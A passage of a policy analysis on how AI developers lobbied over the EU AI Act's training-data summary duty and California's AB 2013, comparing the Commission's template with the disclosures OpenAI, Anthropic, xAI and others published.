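Orr calls the vague summaries that developers have published so far "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, and wants companies to explain how and why they chose their data. Such explanations would help an auditor work out why a model serves some groups badly, but would do little for the photographer, who only needs to know whether the pictures were in the data. They would also be much harder to reconcile with the competitive case for secrecy, because a rival could learn more from a developer's reasons for choosing its data than from a list of sources.

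## How companies lobbied on the EU's documentation duties

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 did not require developers to tell the public what data their models were trained on. It regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, placing strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as policing and hiring, and leaving most others alone. A model like GPT-3, which people can use for many purposes, was hard to classify this way.

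The European Parliament introduced the duty to publish a summary of training data two years later. Companies then lobbied over it until the Commission published the official form in July 2025. Much of the evidence about the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence and obtains documents through freedom of information requests. The documents are good evidence of what the companies asked for, but the group is openly hostile to large technology companies, so its judgements about what the lobbying achieved need more care.

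### Keeping general-purpose models out of the Act

At first the companies wanted lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone. In March 2023 Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The companies had a serious case for this, because a hospital, for example, knows how it will use a model and the developer usually doesn't. But only the developer knows what data the model was trained on, so a law that put every duty on the hospital would have left that data undocumented.

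OpenAI had made much the same case in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, revealed this in TIME the following June, after obtaining a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials. In a passage quoted by International Business Times, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," though it accepted that people could put the model to high-risk uses. The high-risk label carried duties on traceability, transparency and human oversight, as Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations* explains.

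In the published excerpts, OpenAI argued about risk and made no claim about trade secrets. Such a claim would have been awkward for GPT-3, because OpenAI had already published most of the kinds of details about it that the company withheld about GPT-4 six months later.

OpenAI told TIME that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the goal of safe AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act*. But a Commission official who knew about a meeting with the company said that OpenAI had worried about "overregulation" without explaining what good regulation would look like.

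Lawmakers eventually dropped the idea of treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. PYMNTS credits OpenAI with persuading them, which overstates the evidence, because Google and Microsoft wanted the same thing and had far more lobbyists. The early lobbying mostly delayed a decision. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed applying some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the difficult parts later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* reports that both the Council and the Parliament had postponed the question by early 2023.

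### The Parliament's copyright clause

ChatGPT made the question urgent, and in March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. Members of the Parliament reported 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month. By mid-October they had reported 277 such meetings for 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and only about one in ten was with civil society groups.

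The Parliament moved to lighter duties for what it called foundation models. Under Article 28b of its June 2023 text, developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

Lobbying produced this duty too. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed*, trace it to amendments that the Parliament introduced after organisations of authors and other rightsholders raised concerns. The companies had much better access to lawmakers, but the fact that someone lobbied for a demand doesn't show whether it has merit.

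Google and Microsoft then urged the member states to remove the copyright clause, in papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Microsoft called the clause "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta argued that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". It sent the member states a 134-page table comparing the three institutions' versions of the Act, with a fourth column for its own wording.

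None of these objections, at least as quoted, is about trade secrets. Corporate Europe Observatory suggests sarcastically that the copyright lawsuits against the companies influenced their position, which is plausible, but the papers don't show it. The practical objection also has some merit, because copyright arises automatically, without registration, and a developer that has trained on much of the web has no reliable way to separate protected text from the rest.

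### Mistral and the three governments

In the autumn, opponents of the rules made a different argument, that they would crush Europe's own AI companies before they had grown. Mistral, a French developer, had raised €105 million within four weeks of its launch that May. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that the rules would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. He had also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that warned of disproportionate compliance costs and legal liability.

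France, Germany and Italy reportedly took up this cause and opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Meanwhile, the American companies pressed their own case. By October 13, Microsoft had revised its position to suit a proposal for different tiers of model, four days before the press reported the proposal. Google wanted negotiators to reject the top tier and compared it to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing the car.

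Compliance costs are a heavier burden for a company of 18 people, as Mistral then was, than for Google. This argument was stronger against outside audits and risk assessments, which were also under discussion, than against a summary of training data, which is one of the less expensive requirements a law can impose.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory believes that the deal severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI. But the duty to summarise training data survived and became broader, against the wishes of some of the world's largest companies and despite three large member states opposing the rules altogether. The Parliament's version had covered only copyrighted material, while the final version covers all the content used for training, so developers no longer have to work out which texts are protected.

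### What Article 53 requires

The final Act sets three documentation duties for developers of general-purpose models, each with a different audience:

| Provision | What the developer must document | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Architecture, parameter count, training method, data, training compute and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Article 53(1)(b) | What other companies need to know to build on the model, including its architecture and parameter count | Companies that build the model into their own products |
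| Article 53(1)(d) | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training | Everyone |

The first row covers most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Under the Act, developers may therefore not keep such facts entirely to themselves, but only officials receive the fullest account, and they must keep it confidential. That account includes energy use, and the public still has no right to the figure under Article 53, although the case for keeping it secret is weak. Google and Meta had objected in 2023 to reporting their models' environmental impact.

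Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, explains how to read the third duty. The summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, for example by listing the main collections of data. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and should take "due account" of trade secrets and confidential business information.

Companies could cite this wording's reference to trade secrets, while copyright holders could cite its reference to enforcing rights. But "due account" is not an exemption, and Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reads it as a duty to consider trade secrets without "absolute deference" to them. The Act left the AI Office to decide how much detail was enough by writing a template that every developer would have to use. The lobbying then shifted to the template and the Code of Practice.

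### The Code of Practice

The template is compulsory, but the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their other duties, including the confidential documentation and a copyright policy. The AI Office consulted the public on general-purpose AI from July 30 to September 18, 2024, and received more than 430 responses. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission then wrote several drafts of the Code, with comments from nearly 400 organisations.

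*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that the developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. The organisers reportedly invited 15 American companies to these workshops. About 350 other organisations attended larger meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an app, voted for each other's questions, and reacted to speakers with emojis. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

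In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft of the AI Code of Practice "regulatory overreach" that posed "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, publicly described the Code as "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

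The investigation's best evidence of influence concerns a request that Google and Microsoft both made in identical wording. They asked the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the drafters did so in the third draft. This doesn't prove that the two companies' papers caused the change, but a specific request followed by that exact change is stronger evidence than a general complaint followed by a softer text.

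The evidence on copyright is similar but slightly weaker. The second draft called for developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof, and in the third draft developers had only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The third draft also weakened developers' commitments to publish information about how they respect copyright holders' opt-outs. One nonprofit representative said industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". If that is right, companies fought hardest over the subject on which they were most exposed to lawsuits. That would fit the critics' suspicion about motive, but the companies also had a commercial reason to fight the copyright chapter, because it could have restricted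 what data they used.

The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels, Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers only, though regulators have ordinary reasons to meet the companies they will regulate. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

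The investigation also accused the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process of having business ties to developers. Wavestone, the lead consultant, had won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. Wavestone declined to describe its work for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. The other two consultants, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, did not reply. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025.

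The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025. *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), a statement from the German industry association Bitkom, welcomed the Code as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the Act. Meta refused to sign. Google agreed to sign but warned of requirements that expose trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

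### What the template asks for

Two weeks later the Commission published the form for the public summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and applies to open-source models too. A developer must identify itself and the model, describe the languages in the data, and give the date of the newest data. It then accounts for each kind of source:

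- **Public datasets.** The developer names and links to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used in one modality, such as text or images. It describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data.** The developer says whether it has paid for licences from rightsholders, and for which modalities. It need not name the rightsholders.
- **Other private datasets.** The developer names the main ones if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them generally.
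- **Scraped websites.** The developer names its crawlers, explains how they treat paywalls and opt-outs, gives the dates, and lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data.** The developer says whether it trained on people's conversations with its AI models or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
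- **Synthetic data.** The developer names any model on the market whose outputs it trained on, which would reveal distillation, and describes any unreleased model that it used for this.

A final section covers how the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Commission said that, to protect trade secrets, it varied the level of detail it requires. For instance, it asks little about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know what was licensed. That reasoning is sound for copyright holders, but it leaves researchers, and rivals who would like to license the same data, without the information.

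For the total amount of data in each modality, the developer only has to tick one of three boxes:

| Modality | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle box for text is enormous. GPT-3 and Llama 2 would both fall into it, although Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly seven times as much text. Suppose a rival knows that a model has 175 billion parameters and wants to estimate its training compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the developer has ticked the middle box and trained on each token once, the rival gets:

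6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (10⁹ to 10¹³) ≈ 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP

The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is useless. The template also omits the exact mix of sources, for which xAI has made its strongest claim to secrecy.

The list of domains is much more revealing. Hugging Face counted about 4 million domains in FineWeb, a large public dataset of web pages. The top 10% would be 400,000 domains, which would probably cover most of the text, since the top 10,000 alone account for 28% of the pages. The Commission evidently took a narrower view of trade secrets than xAI does.

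Two groups of copyright holders still learn little from the list. One is owners of small websites, whose sites are likely to be among the other 3.6 million domains. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell these owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain, which would be a rough version of membership access.

The other group is anyone whose work reached the developer through a dataset that someone else compiled. Snapshots of Common Crawl, for example, count as a public dataset. A developer that uses them names Common Crawl and explains in general terms how it selected the data, but does not have to list any domains. Outsiders can search Common Crawl, but they can't tell which parts the developer kept.

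### One request and its outcome

Those three boxes seem at first to come from a two-page paper in the German lobby register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. In it, a lobbyist warned that the planned disclosures would endanger trade secrets and security, and recommended: "Instead of precise counts, bands or categories are more appropriate to classify models." The Commission published a template with bands five months later.

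The paper carries no author's name, but according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), Google Germany sent it to the Federal Ministry of Finance on February 17, 2025.

Its timing fits the theory that companies got what they wanted. A month earlier, officials had presented a first outline in the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), with requirements to report the number of tokens or bytes, images, and minutes of audio and video, and to report the size of each kind of source. Both requirements were gone by July.

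Open Future and Mozilla had been pulling in the other direction since June 2024, when Warso and colleagues published their own blueprint for the template. Comparing it with the two official versions shows where each side gained:

| | Blueprint, June 2024 | AI Office outline, January 2025 | Final template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | Exact, including gigabytes | Exact counts | Three bands |
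| Share of each dataset | Percentage of the total | Size of each kind of source | Not required |
| Public datasets named | All | Those above 5% | Those above 3% |
| Scraped domains | Top 5% or 100,000, with weights | Top 10% | Top 10%, without weights |
| Licensed data | Source and type of licence | Total size | Yes or no, and the modality |

The final template is closer to what companies wanted on size, proportions and licensing. The three boxes match Google's paper, but that does not show that Google caused them.

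For a start, Google's sentence is about something else. It proposed bands as a way to classify models, having complained that the Code required "granular parameter counts". The boxes in the template measure training data. Google's complaint about the template was separate and more general: that it would jeopardise trade secrets and security, and that some of it was technically infeasible. (Google's objection to precise parameter counts is also hard to justify on competitive grounds, since most of the Code's documentation was for officials and for companies building on the model.)

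Other companies had asked for less precision earlier. The AI Office's summary of the 2024 consultation listed "precise composition/percentage" among the things that industry did not want to disclose. By January 2025 the office had adopted the principle that developers should reveal "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". Before anyone wrote a draft, lawmakers had also told the Commission in Recital 107 to consider trade secrets. The Commission might well have chosen the same boxes without Google's paper.

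Google also sent the paper to a German ministry. The ministry did not write the template, but the Commission discussed a draft with representatives of the member states, so the ministry could have passed the request on. No public document shows that it did.

The same kind of matching would also make Open Future look influential. Its *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), sent in late January, addressed the rule on naming public datasets in case the AI Office would not require a full list. It asked for a threshold well below 5% and for the rule to allow for the difference in size between text and video, and it warned that a company could avoid naming a large dataset by splitting it into pieces. The final threshold is 3%, it applies to each modality separately, and the developer must measure each dataset "without splitting" it. A developer with 30 public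 text datasets of equal size, each 3.3% of the total, would have named none of them under a 5% threshold and must now name them all.

These three matches are at least as close as Google's. The final template requires a larger share of domains than the blueprint did, though without the weights that would show how much data came from each.

Industry objections as a whole probably had some effect on the boxes. The AI Office had planned exact counts, and Open Future wanted still more detail, so the pressure for less came from elsewhere, possibly from companies, governments or the Commission's own lawyers. The lawyers' part is visible in the July 24 version of the Commission's notice, where a footnote that should cite a court ruling in support of its approach to data size reads only "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach".

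The public knows least about the decisive months, from January to July. Showing influence properly would require the drafts from that period and the comments officials had in front of them at each change. The Commission has said that 111 stakeholders commented. On March 21, 2025, it presented their feedback only in aggregate and announced that talks on the template would continue at the political level, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers, right holders see feedback on EU template*.

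The change to bands did little harm to copyright holders. A novelist gains nothing from knowing whether a developer used 12 trillion tokens or 15 trillion, though a rival or a researcher who wants to estimate compute might. The Commission therefore protected a real commercial interest by allowing bands. Its refusal to require a full list of datasets harmed copyright holders more, because a small collection of pirated books could fall below 3% of the public text.

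Copyright holders had been unhappy well before the final version. In urheber.info's *Intellectual property for all*, a German alliance of authors' organisations called even the January outline "useless for rightsholders". Google considered similar plans a danger to its trade secrets. Both could be right, since the information a rival wants is often not what an author needs.

### The Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

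On March 10, 2026, the Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that Axel Voss had drafted. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution isn't binding, but it goes far beyond the template.

In the preamble to its resolution, the European Parliament (2026) calls for an "itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". It also asserts that mere information about the third-party content a developer used is not a trade secret under EU law. That is too sweeping. A complete list might qualify as a trade secret as a combination, although the presence of one book on it almost certainly would not. In the body of the resolution, the Parliament is more cautious. It asks the Commission to keep improving the template and, in a passage about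 records of web crawling, to balance transparency against trade secrets.

The boldest proposal in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is in paragraph 24, which asks for a "rebuttable presumption" that a developer who does not disclose enough has used the copyrighted works in question. At present, an author who sues usually has to prove that the developer trained a model on a particular book, and the evidence is on the developer's servers. Under the presumption, a court would assume that the developer had used the book unless the developer proved otherwise. If the author won, the developer would also pay reasonable legal costs.

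The Parliament's proposed presumption would change a developer's incentives more than a longer form would. A vague summary now makes it harder to sue the developer, but under the presumption it would make a lawsuit easier to win. A developer with a genuine trade secret could still keep its list from the public if it was willing to show a court enough to rebut the claim. Companies would certainly resist. Google and Microsoft had objected to the Code's much milder copyright measures, saying they reversed the burden of proof, and the Parliament was now proposing to do that openly.

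The European Commission welcomed the resolution but conceded very little. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* defended the template as a "clear and uniform framework" that gives rightsholders insight while taking due account of trade secrets, and pointed again to the voluntary system for requests about particular domains. The Commission promised to monitor how the template works, revise it where necessary, and "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help rightsholders get the information they need. It also promised to look at ways of strengthening their position in disputes over training. It did not say whether it accepted the Parliament's view of trade secrets. It listed paragraph 24 among the points it was answering but did not mention the presumption.

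## What companies published once the law required it

By January 2026, both the European Union and California required developers to describe their training data publicly. The European Commission provided a detailed form. California let developers decide what a "high-level summary" looks like, and the leading companies kept theirs short and general.

### The statements under AB 2013

The text of AB 2013, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve topics that a developer must cover on its website. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* touches on all twelve in fewer than 300 words:

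| AB 2013 topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners' data, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
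| Whether the developer bought or licensed it | Partners give access to some of it; no mention of payment or licences |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning or processing, and why | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected it | Since about 2018, and still collecting |
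| When the developer first used it | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes anything under copyright, and OpenAI says that its data may. OpenAI has contracts with news organisations such as the Associated Press, so it presumably knows that the data does. The date OpenAI gives for first using the data is also puzzling, because it released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI is probably referring to the systems that AB 2013 covers, those released since January 2022, but it doesn't explain this.

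OpenAI also wrote one statement for all its systems, so a customer choosing between two of its models can't learn from it how their training data differs. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the bill was meant to help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy.

Anthropic's statement is longer and goes through the topics in order. Goodwin notes that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, discloses that it uses a general-purpose web crawler, and that it gives more detail on how it reduces the personal information in its models' answers. Neither company names any datasets.

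Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* calls Anthropic's statement possibly the best of its kind but argues that it still breaks the law. The statement gives no dates of first use and refers readers to the models' system cards for the collection period, which Johnston could not find in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. It describes the amount of data as "billions of tokens", while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or 15,000 billion. Johnston estimates that "billions" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude. An error of four orders is believable, but six would mean about a quadrillion tokens. In any case, the law's allowance for general ranges can hardly cover an answer that is wrong by a factor of thousands.

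Johnston also objects that the statement leaves out books. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, yet the statement lists only web pages and data from third parties as outside sources. Anthropic might reply that the books it bought count as data from third parties. The statement also omits the pirated collections that Anthropic downloaded, including LibGen. AB 2013 would require Anthropic to mention them only if it used those copies to develop a system it released, and downloading them doesn't prove that it did.

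The most damaging evidence is an informal experiment in which Johnston asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a statement for an imaginary laboratory that wanted to be as vague as possible. Some of the phrases were nearly identical to ones in Anthropic's statement. If a model can write much of a disclosure without knowing anything about a company's data, readers can't learn much about that data from the disclosure.

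xAI posted its statement on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued California over the law, PPC Land (2026) reports. According to Popular AI, the statement names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI is the only one of the three to have explained its reticence at length, and it did so in court. OpenAI's statement contains no confidentiality reason at all. Goodwin infers that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote theirs to protect trade secrets. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can test a reason that a company hasn't given.

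OpenAI has also opposed a more useful kind of disclosure, which is telling copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, the company's copyright policy counsel, told California legislators not to require this of developers. Gray said that developers were increasingly working with copyright holders, and cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. Such contracts don't help an illustrator who has none and only wants to know whether their work was used.

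California may still press companies to publish more. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law, probably through California's general statute against unfair competition.

### The first year of the EU duty

The EU's requirement that companies publish a summary of their models' training data took effect on August 2, 2025 for new models, but models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the requirement until August 2026.

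OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the only sentence in its system card about the sources of its training data. That sentence mentions information from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November with a list of six kinds of data. Mistral released its 3-series models in December and disclosed that the training data for Mistral Large 3 included what users typed into its products and the answers they received. Google and Mistral were at least clear about user data, but none of the three companies named a dataset or a website. All three had signed the Code of Practice, and Open Future argues that in doing so they expressly accepted the duty to publish a summary.

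Open Future thought the companies might be waiting for someone else to publish first, since nobody could fine them yet. It also thought they might be reluctant to show that they all train on roughly the same public material. If they do, a list of crawled websites would reveal little to a rival, and the competitive reason for withholding it would be weak. But Open Future can't confirm the overlap without the lists.

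Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation found five summaries to assess for a paper they described in Tech Policy Press in March 2026. None came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries in a public dataset, found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard's kinder explanation was that the absent companies were mostly relying on the 2027 deadline. That explains the missing summaries for models such as Grok-4, which xAI had released by July 2025, but not for Claude Fable 5, which Maynard names as Anthropic's flagship at the time, or Mistral's 3-series, because both came out after August 2, 2025. Open Future was right that the new models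 it named were already overdue.

Maynard's list is now out of date, because all three companies have since published summaries. The timing of OpenAI's summaries also supports the theory that companies were waiting for enforcement. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on December 11, 2025, but last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on July 30, 2026, three days before the AI Office could impose fines. It released GPT-5.5 in April and last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on July 29.

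Despite those dates, OpenAI may have first published the summaries before the final week. Maynard included a GPT-5.5 summary in a comparison completed by July 23, so an earlier version must have existed, even though the one from July 29 is labeled "v1". The GPT-5.2 summary may also have had an earlier version. But the researchers had found nothing from OpenAI by early March, so the GPT-5.2 summary was at least eleven weeks late.

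OpenAI was on time with the summary for its next flagship model. It completed the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on September 2, a month after enforcement began and one day before it released the model. Difficulty filling in the form evidently hadn't caused the delays to the earlier summaries.

### What OpenAI tells a copyright holder

The wording of OpenAI's three summaries is almost the same. These are its main answers for GPT-6 Astra:

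| Field on the form | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | The largest box for text, images, audio and video |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, for text |
| Other public datasets | General kinds, such as scientific material, source code and captioned images |
| Commercial licences from rightsholders | "Other", with a note about "broad partnerships" |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
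| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Kinds of website, with no names |
| Users' conversations with the model | No |
| Data from OpenAI's other products | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Respect for opt-outs | GPTBot obeys robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what they may take |

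The most serious omission is the names of the domains OpenAI crawled. The Commission requires a list of the top 10% of crawled domains, but OpenAI names none. It describes them as academic and patent repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services", community sites and "region-specific portals". OpenAI may have written a description because the field's title refers to a "summary" of the most relevant domain names, but the Commission's instructions clearly require a list.

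The answer about public datasets also looks incomplete. OpenAI ticks text, images, video and audio, but names only one dataset, for text. A developer has to name any dataset that supplies more than 3% of its public data in one modality. If no image dataset passed that threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets at 3% each would supply only 99% of the image data. The same applies to audio and video. OpenAI may have used that many datasets, but it doesn't say that it did.

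The Commission wants a yes-or-no answer on licensing, but OpenAI ticks a third box marked "Other". It explains that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to material such as archives, or both. One possible reason for avoiding a plain yes, unrelated to competition or safety, is the copyright litigation in the United States, where evidence that developers pay for training licences can weaken the defence that training is fair use.

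OpenAI's answers about user data are accurate, but someone who read only the first could be misled into thinking that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. OpenAI ticks "no" for conversations with the model itself, as expected for a model that wasn't yet public. It then ticks "yes" for its other products and explains that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to their settings and opt-outs.

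The answer about synthetic data is of more interest to rivals. OpenAI names its own models but not the third-party models it used. The Commission requires developers to name any such models that are on the market, so the omission may matter to the companies that made them.

A photographer with a small website could learn from the GPT-6 Astra summary that OpenAI used more than a billion images, some from public sources. The photographer can block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, from now on and search the website's logs for past visits. But a visit doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the pictures, and few small websites have complete logs going back to about March 2013, when the collection period began. The photographer could also search Common Crawl, but OpenAI names it only as a source of text. In the summary, OpenAI doesn't offer to tell website owners whether it scraped their domains, though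 the Commission recommends this.

A novelist learns even less from what OpenAI published. The company used a US government list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude, but it doesn't disclose which sites it excluded or whether pirated books reached the model in some other way.

Comparing the three summaries shows that the amount of video rose from the middle range for GPT-5.2 to the top range, over a million hours, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says its crawled data starts in about 2018 for the two older models but in 2013 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so somebody else must have collected the oldest material. Common Crawl is an obvious candidate, though OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

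None of the three summaries cites trade secrets, competition or safety as a reason for leaving something out. OpenAI at least gave a brief reason in the GPT-4 report, but in its summary it gives general answers where the Commission requires specific ones, and treats the field as complete. The Commission had already taken trade secrets into account when it decided which fields to require, so a developer that leaves out the domain list is replacing the Commission's judgement with its own.

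### Two rivals with the same wording

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8, was the company's first. xAI published it about a week before the model's release in Europe, even though it was suing to avoid a less detailed disclosure in California. It ticks the largest box for all four kinds of data and "yes" for every kind of source. Asked to list its large public datasets, xAI wrote that it had used text, images, audio and video from publicly available internet sources.

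Much of xAI's text is the same as OpenAI's. Both companies describe their data as "multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". Both obtained private data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". Their descriptions of the crawled domains list nearly the same kinds of website in nearly the same order. One company may have copied the other, or both may have worked from the same draft. At the time, they were in court against each other over trade secrets, and xAI had argued that OpenAI would quickly go after any important dataset it learned about. If the same sentences can describe both companies' data, they reveal no secrets and give the public little information.

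xAI, by then renamed SpacexAI, published a second version on August 12, ten days after enforcement began. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is more specific in several places:

- It names X, the social network, as a source of posts, images and video.
- It discloses that Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of the model, also learned from anonymised records of how people work in Cursor, a coding tool.
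- It fills in a field about other public datasets that the first version left blank.
- It adds that the company uses the same piracy list as OpenAI.

SpacexAI had to update the summary for Grok 4.6 anyway, so the new version wasn't necessarily a response to enforcement. But the company also expanded the part about the data behind Grok 4.5, which the fine-tuning hadn't changed.

The second version is vaguer about which models generated the synthetic data. In July xAI wrote that it used Grok and "internal models". In August it wrote "other models" instead, in a passage that otherwise closely follows OpenAI's. A reader can no longer tell from that answer whether xAI trained Grok on a competitor's outputs.

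xAI can be a little more concrete when it wants to. In a July summary for a voice model, xAI (2026) described its private data as conversations on various topics, recorded in clean, high-quality conditions. An audio company would learn something about xAI's standards from this, though not where to get the same recordings.

### How the summaries compare

The size boxes hardly distinguish one large model from another. In July 2026, Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared eleven entries from nine developers. Six were in the top box for text, with more than 10 trillion tokens, and five were in the middle one. The top group included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, but also SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The top box has no upper limit, so 12 trillion tokens and 50 trillion look the same. Only Bria, which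 trains image models on licensed pictures, added exact figures: up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images.

The kinds of source vary more. Meta, OpenAI and xAI use all six kinds, if OpenAI's answer of "Other" on licensing counts as a yes, as Maynard treats it. Apertus uses only public datasets, and Bria 3.2 uses only licensed data. Google answered three of the six questions. These answers help someone who wants to avoid models trained on user data, for example, but they don't show how much each source contributed, and nobody outside the companies has checked the answers.

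A research group at Trinity College Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), has gone on to grade far more summaries than it had in March. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 in all, of which the group has graded 64 and is working on 16. Its method draws on standards for quality management in software. Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, from A+ down to F. The group's main complaints are that summaries are hard to find, vague and incomplete, which limits their value to rightsholders. Some of the current grades are:

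| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria, Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
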